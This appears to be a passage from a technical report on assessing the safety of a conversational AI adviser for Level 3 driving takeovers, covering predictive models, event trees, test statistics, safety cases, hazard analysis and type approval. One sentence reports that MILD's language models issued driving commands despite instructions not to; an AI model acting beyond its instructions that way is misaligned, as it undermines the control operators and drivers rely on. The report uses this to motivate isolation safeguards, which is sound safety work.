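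The model is of little use so far for choosing between pieces of advice, because the form of the takeover request is not one of its inputs. Drivers in the experiment got eight forms of request, four of which added information about the situation, such as the roadworks ahead and the vehicles behind. The model also starts only when the driver takes control, after an adviser that speaks before the request has had most of its effect. Testing the model on a ninth form of request would therefore show only whether it adapts to what the driver does after taking control. Sun and colleagues recommend adding the request as a separate input.

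### DeepTake

Before a takeover request, an adviser would benefit from knowing how the driver is likely to respond. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2020) used a small neural network to predict whether the driver would take over, how quickly, and how well. The network's inputs are the driver's eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance, the car's motion, the driver's current activity, and a questionnaire from before the drive. The sensor data come from the ten seconds before the request.

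| Prediction | Categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Takes over or does not | 96% |
| Time | Under 2.6 s, 2.6 to 6.1 s, over 6.1 s | 93% |
| Quality | Car moves sideways by less than 3.5 m, 3.5 to 7 m, or 7 to 10 m | 83% |

With five categories for takeover time instead of three, accuracy fell to 77%.

DeepTake's quality categories are crude. A car avoiding an obstacle in its lane should move over by about one lane, so DeepTake labels a sideways movement of 3.5 to 7 metres as high quality. Mia's last-second swerve in the earlier example would probably get the same label as Tom's smooth lane change.

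The data come from 17 people aged 18 to 30, who drove in a simulator with a single monitor and a gaming wheel. The roughly two million observations that Pakdamanian and colleagues mention are sensor readings from 765 events, 45 per person. They say that no person's data appeared in both the training set and the test set, which is the right way to test a model on new drivers. But the final test used 15% of the data, which is only two or three people.

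An accurate classifier can also produce mostly false alarms when the event it predicts is rare. Suppose 2% of drivers won't respond to a takeover request, and DeepTake classifies 96% of each group correctly. In 10,000 takeovers, it would flag 192 of the 200 drivers who won't respond, but also 392 who would have responded, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers an extra "please look ahead" message, but it would be a poor basis for stopping the car.

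DeepTake has not been shown to work with new advice. The takeover request was always the same short tone, although it sometimes sounded without a hazard or failed to sound when there was one. Pakdamanian and colleagues left the type of alarm out of the inputs because it would have given the model information about the future.

This matters because *Considering human/machine interactions*, the same researchers' guidance for the University of York, suggests that a car could warn drivers to engage less with their other activity if the model predicts a slow or poor takeover. As with the readiness software in the simulator section, such a warning would change the glances the model relies on.

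### A Bayesian network of drivers and warnings

A Bayesian network represents causes and effects as a diagram, with a table of probabilities for each effect. One table might give the probability of late braking in light and heavy traffic, with and without a warning. The developer can change one input and calculate the new probability of a collision.

At UCLA, Camila Correa-Jullian led the development of such a network for Level 3 takeovers, and her team ran the tailgating experiments described earlier to validate it. *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, from UC Davis, reports that the probability of a collision was 6% with warnings and up to 52% without them. The effect is large, but the participants had practised responding to the same on-screen instruction to brake.

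Sources differ on how far the researchers have validated the network. UC Davis says the network captured the relationships between the driver, the car and the surroundings well, but gives no figure for how accurately it predicts what a new driver will do. The abstract of *Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving Systems*, the 2025 dissertation behind the project, describes the causal model as experimentally validated. In their July 2026 paper on the same experiments, Correa-Jullian and colleagues leave building and validating the complete network to future work. The experiments probably support some of the network's links, such as the one from warnings to collisions, without testing the predictions of the complete network.

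The network also hasn't been tested on unfamiliar advice. The experiments compared one warning with no warning, so they provide no data for a table that includes a wrong warning or a conversation.

### An event tree for 10,000 takeovers

A developer can start with an event tree, which is much simpler than a Bayesian network. It divides takeovers into branches according to what the adviser does, then multiplies the number of takeovers in each branch by that branch's failure rate. In an example where all the inputs are invented, 2% of 10,000 takeovers without an adviser fail.

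| What the adviser does | Takeovers | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives useful advice | 7,000 | 1% | 70 |
| Stays silent | 2,700 | 2% | 54 |
| Gives wrong advice | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Total with the adviser | 10,000 | 1.54% | 154 |
| Total without the adviser | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |

The adviser prevents 46 failures, almost a quarter of the total. Although only 3% of its advice branches go wrong in this example, counted over all takeovers, they produce a fifth of the remaining failures. The benefit disappears if the failure rate after wrong advice reaches:

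(200 − 70 − 54) ÷ 300 = 25.3%

The developer can decide what to measure first by giving each input a plausible range and checking whether any value in that range would make the adviser useless. In the next table, which changes one input at a time, any extra wrong advice replaces useful advice.

| Input | Assumed | Plausible range | Total failures | No benefit at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate after useful advice | 1% | 0.5% to 2% | 119 to 224 | 1.7% |
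| Failure rate after wrong advice | 10% | 5% to 40% | 139 to 244 | 25.3% |
| Failure rate in silence | 2% | 2% to 4% | 154 to 208 | 3.7% |
| Share of takeovers with wrong advice | 3% | 1% to 6% | 136 to 181 | 8.1% |

These ranges are also invented. The first three include values at which the adviser does more harm than good, so experiments should start with those inputs. The fourth range includes no such values, and software tests can estimate the fourth input fairly cheaply.

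Developers are more likely to overlook the adviser's silence than any other input. Drivers who have come to expect a warning may take silence to mean that the road is clear, so the silent branch may need a higher failure rate than the one for a car without an adviser. An experiment can measure this by letting people get used to the adviser, then giving them a takeover in which it gives no warning.

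The tree's result also depends on how often takeovers fail without advice. If useful advice always halves that rate and wrong advice always makes it 10%, the adviser causes more failures than it prevents when the rate without advice is below about 0.8%. This is an argument for giving no advice during easy takeovers.

Finally, some branches may involve harder scenes than others, so the evaluation should compare each branch with similar takeovers made without advice, rather than with the overall 2%.

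### What 20 drivers can show

Small experiments can settle some of these questions but not others. If all of n independent takeovers succeed, the 95% lower bound for the success rate is:

0.05^(1/n)

If all 20 of 20 takeovers succeed, the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is about 86%. If the true rate were 86%, there would still be a 5% chance of 20 successes in a row.

| Takeovers without a failure | 95% upper bound for the failure rate |
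|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A quick approximation for the upper bound is 3 ÷ n. The takeovers should come from different drivers.

The first row underlies an automotive test of controllability, which is drivers' ability to avoid harm when a system fails. The Code of Practice from RESPONSE 3, a European project on driver assistance, recommends 20 valid test runs per scenario. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in car electronics, accepts 20 successes out of 20 as support for its class C2, and rounds the lower bound to 85%. But C2 is for situations that at least 90% of drivers can control, and showing this with the same confidence would take 29 successes out of 29. The test is therefore partly a convention, backed by expert judgement as well as statistics.

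Twenty successes are also far too few to show that an adviser makes takeovers safe, because they are compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%, seven times the event tree's rate without an adviser. Comparing two conditions takes even more drivers, as the simulator section showed.

But a test with 20 drivers can provide useful evidence about wrong advice, because the limit on the failure rate there is 25.3%. If the adviser gives each driver one wrong message and at most one takeover fails, the upper bound is 21.6% or lower, which is below the limit. However, a good design could easily fail this test. A design with a true failure rate of 10% would have only a 39% chance of passing. With 60 drivers, the developer could allow nine failures, and the same design would pass about 93% of the time.

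### Borrowing evidence

Three thousand takeovers are too many for a simulator study, and studying rarer failures takes far more. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) call this problem the "approval trap" in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system. Anyone who builds a car first and then tries to prove its safety by driving it would need a large fleet and many years. Werling and colleagues propose testing the components and combining the results.

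Their illustration is a car that brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's failure rate as:

(failures + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2)

This is the Bayesian average if every failure rate seemed equally likely before the test. If the sensors fail independently, the car misses about 1 pedestrian in 91,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take roughly 100 times as many encounters.

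This result depends mostly on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If heavy spray blinded all three sensors in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, the failure rate would be about ten times higher. An adviser and its driver can also fail together, because dirty cones and faded markings are hard for both to recognize. Multiplying their error rates would then underestimate how often both fail.

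Bayesian methods can also include evidence from an earlier system. Suppose 2 of 200 takeovers failed with an older adviser, and none of 20 has failed with the new one. The developer can count the older takeovers in full, ignore them, or give them a reduced weight:

| Weight of each older takeover | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 1.4% |

The estimate varies by a factor of more than three depending on the weight, and the new data can't show which weight is right. The developer should choose the weight before the test and explain the choice, or report the whole table.

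Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires fewer assumptions. The developer makes only a limited claim about what the earlier evidence shows, such as "we are 80% confident that at most 1% of takeovers fail". The method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs that fits the claim. To find out whether the failure rate is below 5%, it places the 80% at a rate of exactly 1% and the other 20% just above 5%. After n takeovers without a failure:

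confidence = 0.8 × 0.99ⁿ ÷ (0.8 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.95ⁿ)

The number of takeovers needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on the initial claim.

| Initial confidence in a rate of 1% or less | Takeovers needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 72 |
| 80% | 38 |
| 90% | 19 |

A standard test without any earlier evidence needs 59, so earlier evidence saves effort only if it was already fairly strong. A single failure would reduce the confidence to zero, because the least favourable beliefs would then place the 80% at a failure rate of zero, which the failure has just ruled out. To claim anything after that, the developer would also have to justify a minimum failure rate.

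Even a careful calculation based on evidence from another system may not apply to the new one, because a new voice, a different sentence or a model update can change what drivers do. Some inputs are safer to borrow than others. The failure rate without an adviser should carry over reasonably well if the car, the drivers and the roads are similar. The time people take to move their hands to the wheel probably will too. How often drivers obey a wrong message depends on how convincing the adviser sounds and how often it has been right before, so the developer should measure that again for each new adviser.

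## Safety cases for a system not yet built

A developer still has to show how borrowed, guessed and measured figures support a conclusion about safety. Engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Most of the evidence is missing while the adviser is only a design, but the developer can already work out what has to be true for the adviser to be safe and which test results should stop the project.

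### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "The adviser names the open lane correctly." Evidence is a record of what people observed, such as the adviser's messages on 1,000 recorded approaches to roadworks. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, or why several smaller claims together support a larger one.

Every claim also has a context, meaning the conditions it covers. Tests of advice in German on dry motorways do not support a claim about advice in English in the rain. An assumption is something the developer takes to be true without proving it, for example that drivers can hear the cabin speakers over a film.

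Many engineers draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Claims, which GSN calls goals, go in rectangles. A parallelogram under a goal holds the strategy for dividing it into smaller goals, and a circle at the end of a branch holds the evidence. Context goes in rounded boxes at the side, and assumptions go in ovals marked "A". A small diamond under a goal means nobody has developed it yet, so the tree for an unbuilt adviser has many diamonds.

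A tidy Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram can still contain a bad argument. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that GSN organises an argument but offers little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. They add that people sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

Omissions are also hard to see in a tree. Suppose the developer divides "The adviser does not make takeovers more dangerous" into claims about wrong, late and missing advice. All three could be true, and the adviser could still make takeovers more dangerous by distracting drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, therefore ask for a "side claim" that the list is complete, supported by its own evidence. A hazard analysis can supply some of that evidence, but it cannot prove that the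 list is complete.

### Writing the case before the adviser exists

In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) report from experience that carmakers commonly leave the safety case until the end, and argue for developing the safety argument and the vehicle together. They adopt three stages from the safety engineer Tim Kelly. Engineers write a preliminary case after reviewing the requirements, an interim case after the initial design and early tests, and an operational case before the system enters service.

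The claims in a preliminary safety case are conditional. For a finished product, a developer might claim that fewer than 2% of takeovers fail. For the unbuilt adviser, the event tree in the previous section supports only a claim such as "The adviser reduces failed takeovers if it gives wrong advice in no more than 3% of takeovers, if fewer than a quarter of the drivers who get wrong advice fail, and if the tree's other inputs are right." The arithmetic is sound, but there is no evidence yet that the conditions hold.

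Each claim should therefore carry one of three labels.

| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported now | Evidence exists for this car or component | The existing car sounds its takeover request ten seconds before a known lane closure |
| Supported by analogy | Evidence exists for a similar system, and the developer has listed the differences | A short conversation makes bored drivers more alert, as in the test-track study with Zoe |
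| Awaiting a named test | The developer has specified a test and a pass mark | Most drivers cope with one wrong message, to be tested with 60 people in a simulator |

Listing the differences makes it easier to judge how far an analogy holds. The people who talked to Zoe, for instance, were not watching a film and did not have to find an open lane. The test in the last row also needs a date and someone responsible for it, because otherwise the label expresses only a hope. For gaps in the reasoning, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a blunter reminder, an unsupported side claim that reads "something missing here".

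Drafting a safety case early can expose missing claims, as an example in the 2026 paper by Loba and colleagues shows. In the example, an automated truck leaves the conditions it can drive in, for instance because of heavy snow. The template they start from includes claims that the truck measures the conditions correctly and recognises when it has left its limits, but no claim that it then responds. They add a claim that recognition leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre, and conclude that the template itself needs correcting. A safety case for an adviser could easily have the same gap if it included a claim that the system detects a sleeping driver but no claim about what happens next.

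The top claim of a safety case should match the next decision. To try the adviser on a closed track, the developer has to show that the trial is safe with its foam barriers and safety driver. This takes far less evidence than showing that the adviser is ready for sale, and it lets the project continue without anyone claiming that prematurely.

### "It cannot control the car"

Developers of advisory systems have a tempting shortcut:

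1. A car crashes because of how it moves.
2. The adviser cannot steer, brake or accelerate.
3. Therefore the adviser cannot cause a crash.

The second step is fairly easy to support. Engineers can put the adviser on a separate computer, block every path to the controls and send forbidden commands to check that they have no effect. These precautions are worth taking because MILD's language models produced some driving commands despite instructions not to.

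Even if the adviser cannot control the car directly, it can still create danger, because its purpose is to influence the driver, who can steer, brake and accelerate. Its advice is useful only if it can affect how the car moves, so a developer who claims that it makes takeovers safer must accept that it could also make them more dangerous.

An AI that advises drivers can cause harm by distracting them. A driver who is listening to an explanation or thinking of an answer may not check the mirror. The AI can also delay a driver who waits for the end of a sentence before acting.

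False confidence is harder to see. A page by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf in the University of York's guidance on human-machine interaction describes automation bias, in which people do worse with a supporting technology than without it. Their example is a driver who misses an obstacle because the system gave no alert, but who would have seen it in an ordinary car. Telling people to be careful may not prevent such errors. In a healthcare case study cited in the guidance, people were prone to them even if they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and said they did not trust the technology. One case from another field does not show how common the problem would be in cars, but it is a good reason not to rely on a disclaimer.

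The adviser can also wrongly conclude that the driver is ready. If it accepts the driver's "I'm ready" and stops preparing them, the driver loses help they needed. The error is worse if the adviser passes its conclusion to the automation, which then shortens the warning or delays the takeover request. An adviser whose estimates change what the car does is no longer purely advisory, even if it isn't connected to the steering.

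An AI adviser may need a safety case even though passengers and navigation systems also give bad advice and nobody writes one for a passenger. Unlike a passenger, the adviser seems to speak for the car, and a driver who has been watching a film has little else to go on. A software error can also mislead every driver of the same model at the same roadworks. The shortcut supports only the narrower claim that the adviser cannot move the car unless a person or another system acts on what it says.

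### A hazard analysis of advice

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such indirect routes to harm. Nancy Leveson developed it for accidents that arise from interactions between parts, even when the parts work correctly. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer disabled a thruster in mid-air because its software, working as designed, had wrongly registered a landing. An adviser could also work as designed and wrongly register a driver as attentive because he faces the road with open eyes, when he is thinking about the film.

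*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the method for practitioners in four steps. The analyst first defines the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is death or injury, and the hazard is a car that reaches the closed lane when nobody who understands the situation is in control. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what. The automation controls the car and issues the takeover request, the adviser speaks to the driver, and the driver controls the car after taking over. The adviser receives camera images and the driver's answers as feedback.

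The next step is to look for unsafe control actions. Advice is an unusual control action because the driver can ignore it, but there is a precedent for including it. One of the unsafe actions in *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024) is a car's failure to give its driver enough clear information about a brake fault during a lane change.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that whether a control action is unsafe depends on its context. For example, the message "You can keep watching" is fine five kilometres before roadworks but dangerous 300 metres before them. The analyst therefore asks what would happen in each context if a piece of advice were missing, wrong, mistimed, or ended too soon or too late. The times in this table are invented design values.

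| Advice | What could happen at the roadworks | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The adviser has lost its data feed, and the driver takes silence to mean that the road is clear | The adviser announces at once that it has stopped monitoring |
| Wrong | "The left lane is open" sends the driver towards the barrier | The adviser names a lane only if the camera and the roadworks data agree, and otherwise asks the driver to look at the road |
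| Too early | The driver hears about the closure five minutes ahead and forgets it | The adviser repeats the message 30 to 60 seconds before the takeover request |
| Too late | "Merge right" makes the driver swerve without checking the mirror | The adviser starts no advice about changing lanes after the takeover request |
| Ends too soon | The takeover request cuts off "Move right after the lorry" after two words | No message may become dangerous if it stops at any word |
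| Ends too late | The adviser is still explaining the roadworks when the request sounds | The adviser falls silent within 0.2 seconds of the request |

Engineers usually derive a requirement by stating the opposite of an unsafe action. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) reports 27 unsafe actions for a fully automated car, and one of the resulting requirements is that the driving software must always provide a valid path on a motorway. That wording suits a car that has to steer continuously, but "the adviser must always warn" would be a bad requirement because an adviser could meet it by warning constantly.

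In the last step, the analyst asks what could cause each unsafe action and why good advice might fail. The driver could be wearing headphones, or could mistake the adviser's voice for a character in the film. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) recommends checking for unclear feedback, mistaken ideas about how the system behaves, and errors in instructions. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf describe an easily missed situation in which someone borrows or rents a car and drives it by habits learned in their own. A person whose own car always announces lane closures may expect a rental car to do the same when it cannot.

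STPA finds scenarios but does not estimate how likely they are. *UniSTPA* (2025) mentions work by Liao and colleagues that combines STPA with a Bayesian network to analyse human error in Level 3 takeovers. At the design stage, the list of scenarios is probably more useful than the probabilities, most of which would be guesses.

The most important requirement for the roadworks is a fallback that works without the adviser:

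- The car's own system issues the takeover request ten seconds before the barrier, whether the adviser is working, frozen, talking or switched off.
- The request has its own sound and does not pass through the adviser's software.
- Nothing the adviser produces can delay, shorten or cancel the request.
- If the driver does not respond, the car performs its minimal risk manoeuvre.

Engineers can test all of this by deliberately crashing the adviser's software at different moments, but those tests cover only the technical system. A driver who has come to rely on early warnings may respond badly to a takeover request that works perfectly, so the safety case needs a separate claim about dependence.

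### A worked case for the roadworks

Suppose the Level 3 car is already on sale and the adviser is still a design. The top claim is that adding the adviser does not make failed takeovers at motorway lane closures more common than in the same car without it. The claim applies to adult drivers using one named version of the adviser on dry or wet motorways at up to 100 km/h.

This comparative claim is narrower than the usual top claim. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) recommends claiming the absence of unreasonable risk, which is how the car industry defines safety. The comparative claim is easier to test, but it takes the car's existing risk as given, so the case also has to refer to the car's own safety case.

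Testing the top claim directly would take about 2,400 drivers in each group to rule out a rise in failures from 2% to 3%. The developer can instead divide the claim into five subclaims. The pass marks below are invented, though some follow from the event tree.

| Subclaim | Evidence and label | Defeater | Withdraw the claim if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advice is correct and timely | Replay of 1,000 recorded lane closures that people have labelled. Awaiting test | The recordings may leave out roadworks that appeared overnight | More than 20 approaches produce wrong or late advice |
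| Most drivers cope with wrong advice | One wrong message to each of 60 drivers in a simulator. Awaiting test | People may obey less readily in a simulator than in a car they trust | Ten or more drivers fail |
| The adviser recognises unready drivers | Questions about the scene to 100 drivers it has judged ready. Awaiting test | Readiness on an empty road may not last into a difficult scene | More than five name the wrong lane |
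| The takeover request works without the adviser | Test records of the existing car. Supported now. Deliberate software crashes with the adviser installed. Awaiting test | The two systems may share a speaker or power supply | Any request is late, inaudible or missing |
| Drivers do not become dependent on the adviser | Ten drives with the adviser, then a takeover in which it stays silent. Awaiting test | Automation bias occurs in other fields | Drivers look at the road more than 0.5 s later, on average, than people who never had the adviser |

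The limit of 20 in the first row keeps the 95% upper bound just below the 3% in the conditional claim. Five wrong answers in the readiness row suggest that about ten drivers did not know the answer, since some would have guessed correctly.

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish undercutting defeaters, which weaken the link between the evidence and the claim, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false. For example, recordings that leave out new roadworks would undercut a claim based on them. Automation bias comes close to rebutting the claim about dependence, so the developer should expect problems with that claim and test it early.

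*When Context Dominates* (2026) gives the readiness defeater some support. It describes takeover performance as depending on how the task's demands, the driver's mental resources and their awareness of the situation interact. A driver who passed a check in light traffic may need another one when lorries fill the open lane. It would also help to measure whether drivers know when the car is driving itself. Hentati and Moldovan (2026), in *Integrating Human-Centred Design Approach Into the Safety Assurance of CCAM Systems*, list a "mode confusion rate" for this, the percentage of events in which the driver is wrong about the current mode. Their framework, from the EU-funded CERTAIN project, has no test results yet.

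The developer can respond to a defeater by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the design, for example by adding live roadworks data. A defeater that neither response resolves remains as a residual doubt, which somebody has to accept openly before the system goes into use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that the case has failed if the doubt is serious and nobody can reduce it.

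Evidence can also agree with a claim and still be nearly worthless. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe, by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, runs from −1 to 1:

weight = (P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)) ÷ (P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false))

Applied to the claim that a driver is ready, with invented percentages, it gives:

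| Evidence | Ready drivers | Unready drivers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "I'm ready" | 95% | 80% | 0.09 |
| Names the open lane | 90% | 50% | 0.29 |
| Names the open lane and the vehicle alongside | 70% | 10% | 0.75 |

"I'm ready" is weak evidence that a driver is ready, because most unready drivers would say it too. The two-part answer is much better evidence, but it takes longer and 30% of ready drivers would fail to give it. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer ratings such as "low" and "high" to exact figures, which seems wise when the percentages are guesses.

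At the design stage, the only evidence that counts as "supported now" is about the existing car's takeover request. That evidence is enough to justify replay tests, which put nobody at risk, and then a simulator study, but it is far from enough to justify selling the system.

### Four approaches compared

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) found no agreement on a single method for making a safety case for automated driving, and the 2026 paper by Loba and colleagues still describes competing approaches. The four approaches below serve different purposes, so a developer could combine them.

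| Approach | What it adds | Use on a real system |
|---|---|---|
| Safety argumentation by design (Loba and colleagues, 2026) | Stages for the argument, and rules for updating it | A small example about automated trucks |
| Requirement-based structuring (Loba and colleagues, 2025) | Ten requirements for what the argument must contain | A detailed model from a truck project, which the paper only outlines |
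| Assurance 2.0 (Bloomfield and Rushby) | Stricter reasoning, defeaters and weighing of evidence | Partly applied to Wayve's driving system by Chen and colleagues |
| York's guidance (Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf) | Ways in which people misunderstand, overtrust and adapt to automation | Examples from research and accidents, without a worked case |

Requirement-based structuring gives the developer a checklist. It separates arguments about the product from arguments about the organisation that builds it, and it calls for a "soundness argument" that explains how the team looked for weaknesses, for example through defeaters and independent reviews. The model comes from ATLAS-L4, a German project on automated trucks, and has co-authors from the truck maker MAN and the testing company TÜV SÜD. The soundness argument matters most for a system not yet built, but the paper does not discuss its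 contents in depth.

The trial of Assurance 2.0 at Wayve comes closest of the four to a published test on a real product. Wayve is a British company whose system drives with a single neural network. Chen and colleagues divide development into 15 stages and examine the people, machines, methods, materials and environment in each, and how to measure them. A full case would have at least 150 subcases, and the paper presents three groups of them.

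Much of the evidence in these groups is CVs, audit reports and requirements documents, which can show that qualified people followed a sensible process but not that the car drives safely. The published tables also have no column for defeaters, one of the main things Assurance 2.0 adds. Chen and colleagues call their qualitative measures insufficient for complex evidence. The trial shows that a company can organise a large case this way, but not that the method finds more dangers than an ordinary safety case.

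York's guidance has the least formal structure but deals most directly with an adviser's main risks. A developer could include a claim such as "The driver responds correctly" under any of the other approaches, but would need to know about automation bias to see why that claim might fail. A developer could sensibly combine the human hazards from York, the defeaters from Assurance 2.0, and the structure and update rules from the two papers by Loba and colleagues.

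### Confirmation bias and paperwork

The most serious objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case should have exposed the danger, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official Nimrod Review (2009) found that the people who produced it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and that the work had become a box-ticking exercise. Loba and colleagues (2026) cite the review as a warning against collecting evidence first and building the argument around whatever is available.

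An unbuilt adviser has no 30-year record to encourage complacency, but its team could still become complacent because the adviser cannot control the car. Early safety cases are also vulnerable because the team has few facts and a strong interest in continuing. Loba and colleagues call avoiding liability a key reason to build a safety argument, but a company that expects to defend the document in court may be reluctant to include reasons why the product could be dangerous.

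The paperwork problem gets worse as a safety case grows. In the Wayve example, the row about running the tests contains a claim about the people who set up the test environment, apparently copied from the row above. The mistake is harmless, but in a case with 150 subcases a dangerous one could be just as hard to notice.

Listing defeaters is one reply, since the authors have to write down how they might be wrong, though they can still choose easy ones. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes personal bias and missing hazards among the possible defeaters, so the team also has to question its own list. A stronger version is a counter-case, the best argument someone can build that the adviser makes takeovers more dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this, as does *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection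 of technical notes on self-driving vehicles.

Independent reviewers have less reason to want a particular answer. Bloomfield and Rushby consider them a good defence but observe that they usually review the work only periodically, and mostly towards the end. For an AI adviser, a reviewer should see the preliminary case, while the design is still easy to change, and should have the authority to stop the next trial.

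Fixing the criteria in advance, as with the limits for takeover quality, stops a developer from moving the pass mark later, but the developer can still choose an easy one. Assurance 2.0 doesn't prevent this because it sets no threshold for how strong the evidence has to be, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes. The developer should therefore give the reviewer the pass marks and the reasons for them before testing starts. There seems to be little direct evidence on how well any of these remedies work, but the counter-case and the early pass marks take so little effort that leaving them out would be hard to justify.

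### What reopens the case

A change to the adviser can remove the support for some subclaims and leave others intact. Before launch, the developer should record which kinds of change affect which subclaims, so that nobody has to decide under pressure which tests to repeat.

| Change | Subclaims to reopen |
|---|---|
| New language model or new instructions | Correct advice, coping with wrong advice, recognising unready drivers, dependence |
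| More natural voice, same words | Coping with wrong advice, dependence |
| New supplier of roadworks data | Correct advice |
| Top speed raised from 100 to 130 km/h | All five |
| Adviser moved to the computer that issues the takeover request | The takeover request, and the timing of the advice |

Test results from an old version of a system do not automatically count for the new version. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a tool that judges test results and that engineers validated on a previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed a little, the old validation is no evidence about the changed requirements, and Bloomfield and Rushby give it no weight until the engineers know more about the tool and the changes. The same applies to replay results from an old language model.

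The safety case can also go out of date even if the software stays the same. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf warn that models of driver behaviour may become outdated as drivers get used to automation. Loba and colleagues recommend monitoring claims with safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a set limit. One indicator for their truck is how often it fails to detect snowfall. One for the adviser could be the share of drivers who look up within two seconds of a message.

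When an indicator crosses its limit, the engineers look for the cause. Sometimes the limit was unrealistic and they only need to correct it. Blaming the limit is also a convenient excuse, so the independent reviewer should approve any change to it. In other cases, the engineers have to change the adviser or add a missing claim to the safety case. New standards and accidents can also reopen the case.

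Loba and colleagues insist that a system in use should never be without a valid safety argument. If a subclaim fails after launch, the developer may therefore have to switch the adviser off while investigating. This is possible because the takeover request is independent of the adviser, but drivers will have grown used to the adviser, so the developer needs the result of the dependence test before launch. If the adviser is switched off, the developer should tell drivers before their next trip.

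## What type approval and standards ask for

A developer can write a safety case for an adviser voluntarily, but whether a regulator will ask for one depends on the car. In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority has to check a new model against technical rules before the carmaker can sell it, a process called type approval. Many of these rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a body under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its members wrote them mainly for the car's own equipment, so they affect an adviser mostly through the driving system it gives advice about.

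### An adviser in a Level 2 car

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. It took effect in September 2024 and lists overreliance as a risk. An AI adviser that only talks to the driver is not such a system, so it doesn't need its own approval under this regulation.

The regulation still limits what a carmaker can sensibly let an adviser tell drivers. The assistance system must monitor whether drivers are engaged and warn them if they look away from the road for about five seconds. A driver who acted on the advice "You can continue reading" would soon set off that warning. The carmaker would also struggle to argue that its design discourages overreliance if the adviser encourages it. But the regulation contains no test in which people hear an adviser's messages and report what they feel free to do.

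If the assistance system automatically adopts a following gap that the adviser suggests, the carmaker should treat the adviser as part of that system and include it in the approval.

The existing rules closest to covering advice are those for simple warnings. EU law requires new cars to warn drowsy and distracted drivers, and manufacturers have to test the drowsiness warning with people who rate themselves on the Karolinska scale, which the Zoe study also used. A UN meeting in March 2026 considered similar regulations for both warnings, and the EU's position for that meeting is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A drowsiness test checks whether the car warns the driver at the right time, but not whether the driver then drives better.

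The criteria for assessing driver readiness are even less definite. ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) defines terms and a framework for Level 2 but contains no technical requirements for monitoring the driver's state. It could help developers compare their readiness estimates, but not determine whether an estimate is good enough.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, thinks the newer UN rules for assisted driving already demand too much of people. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, it argues that drivers pay less attention as the system becomes more capable, although they remain legally responsible and may have to intervene in a split second. ETSC also criticises the main safeguard, a requirement that drivers stay visually engaged. The concern is reasonable, and an AI adviser might help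 drivers understand what they see or give them another reason to stop watching the road.

### Ten seconds in a Level 3 car

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, the kind of Level 3 system in the roadworks example. Unlike the Level 2 rules, it regulates the takeover in detail. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting its minimal risk manoeuvre, except after a severe failure. This minimum wait isn't evidence that every driver is ready to take over within ten seconds.

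The regulation also distinguishes between events the car knows about in advance, such as the end of a motorway, and events it doesn't. For a known event, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver never responds. The car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s² during this manoeuvre, so at 100 km/h it needs at least:

10 × 27.8 + 27.8² ÷ (2 × 4) = 278 + 96 = 374 metres

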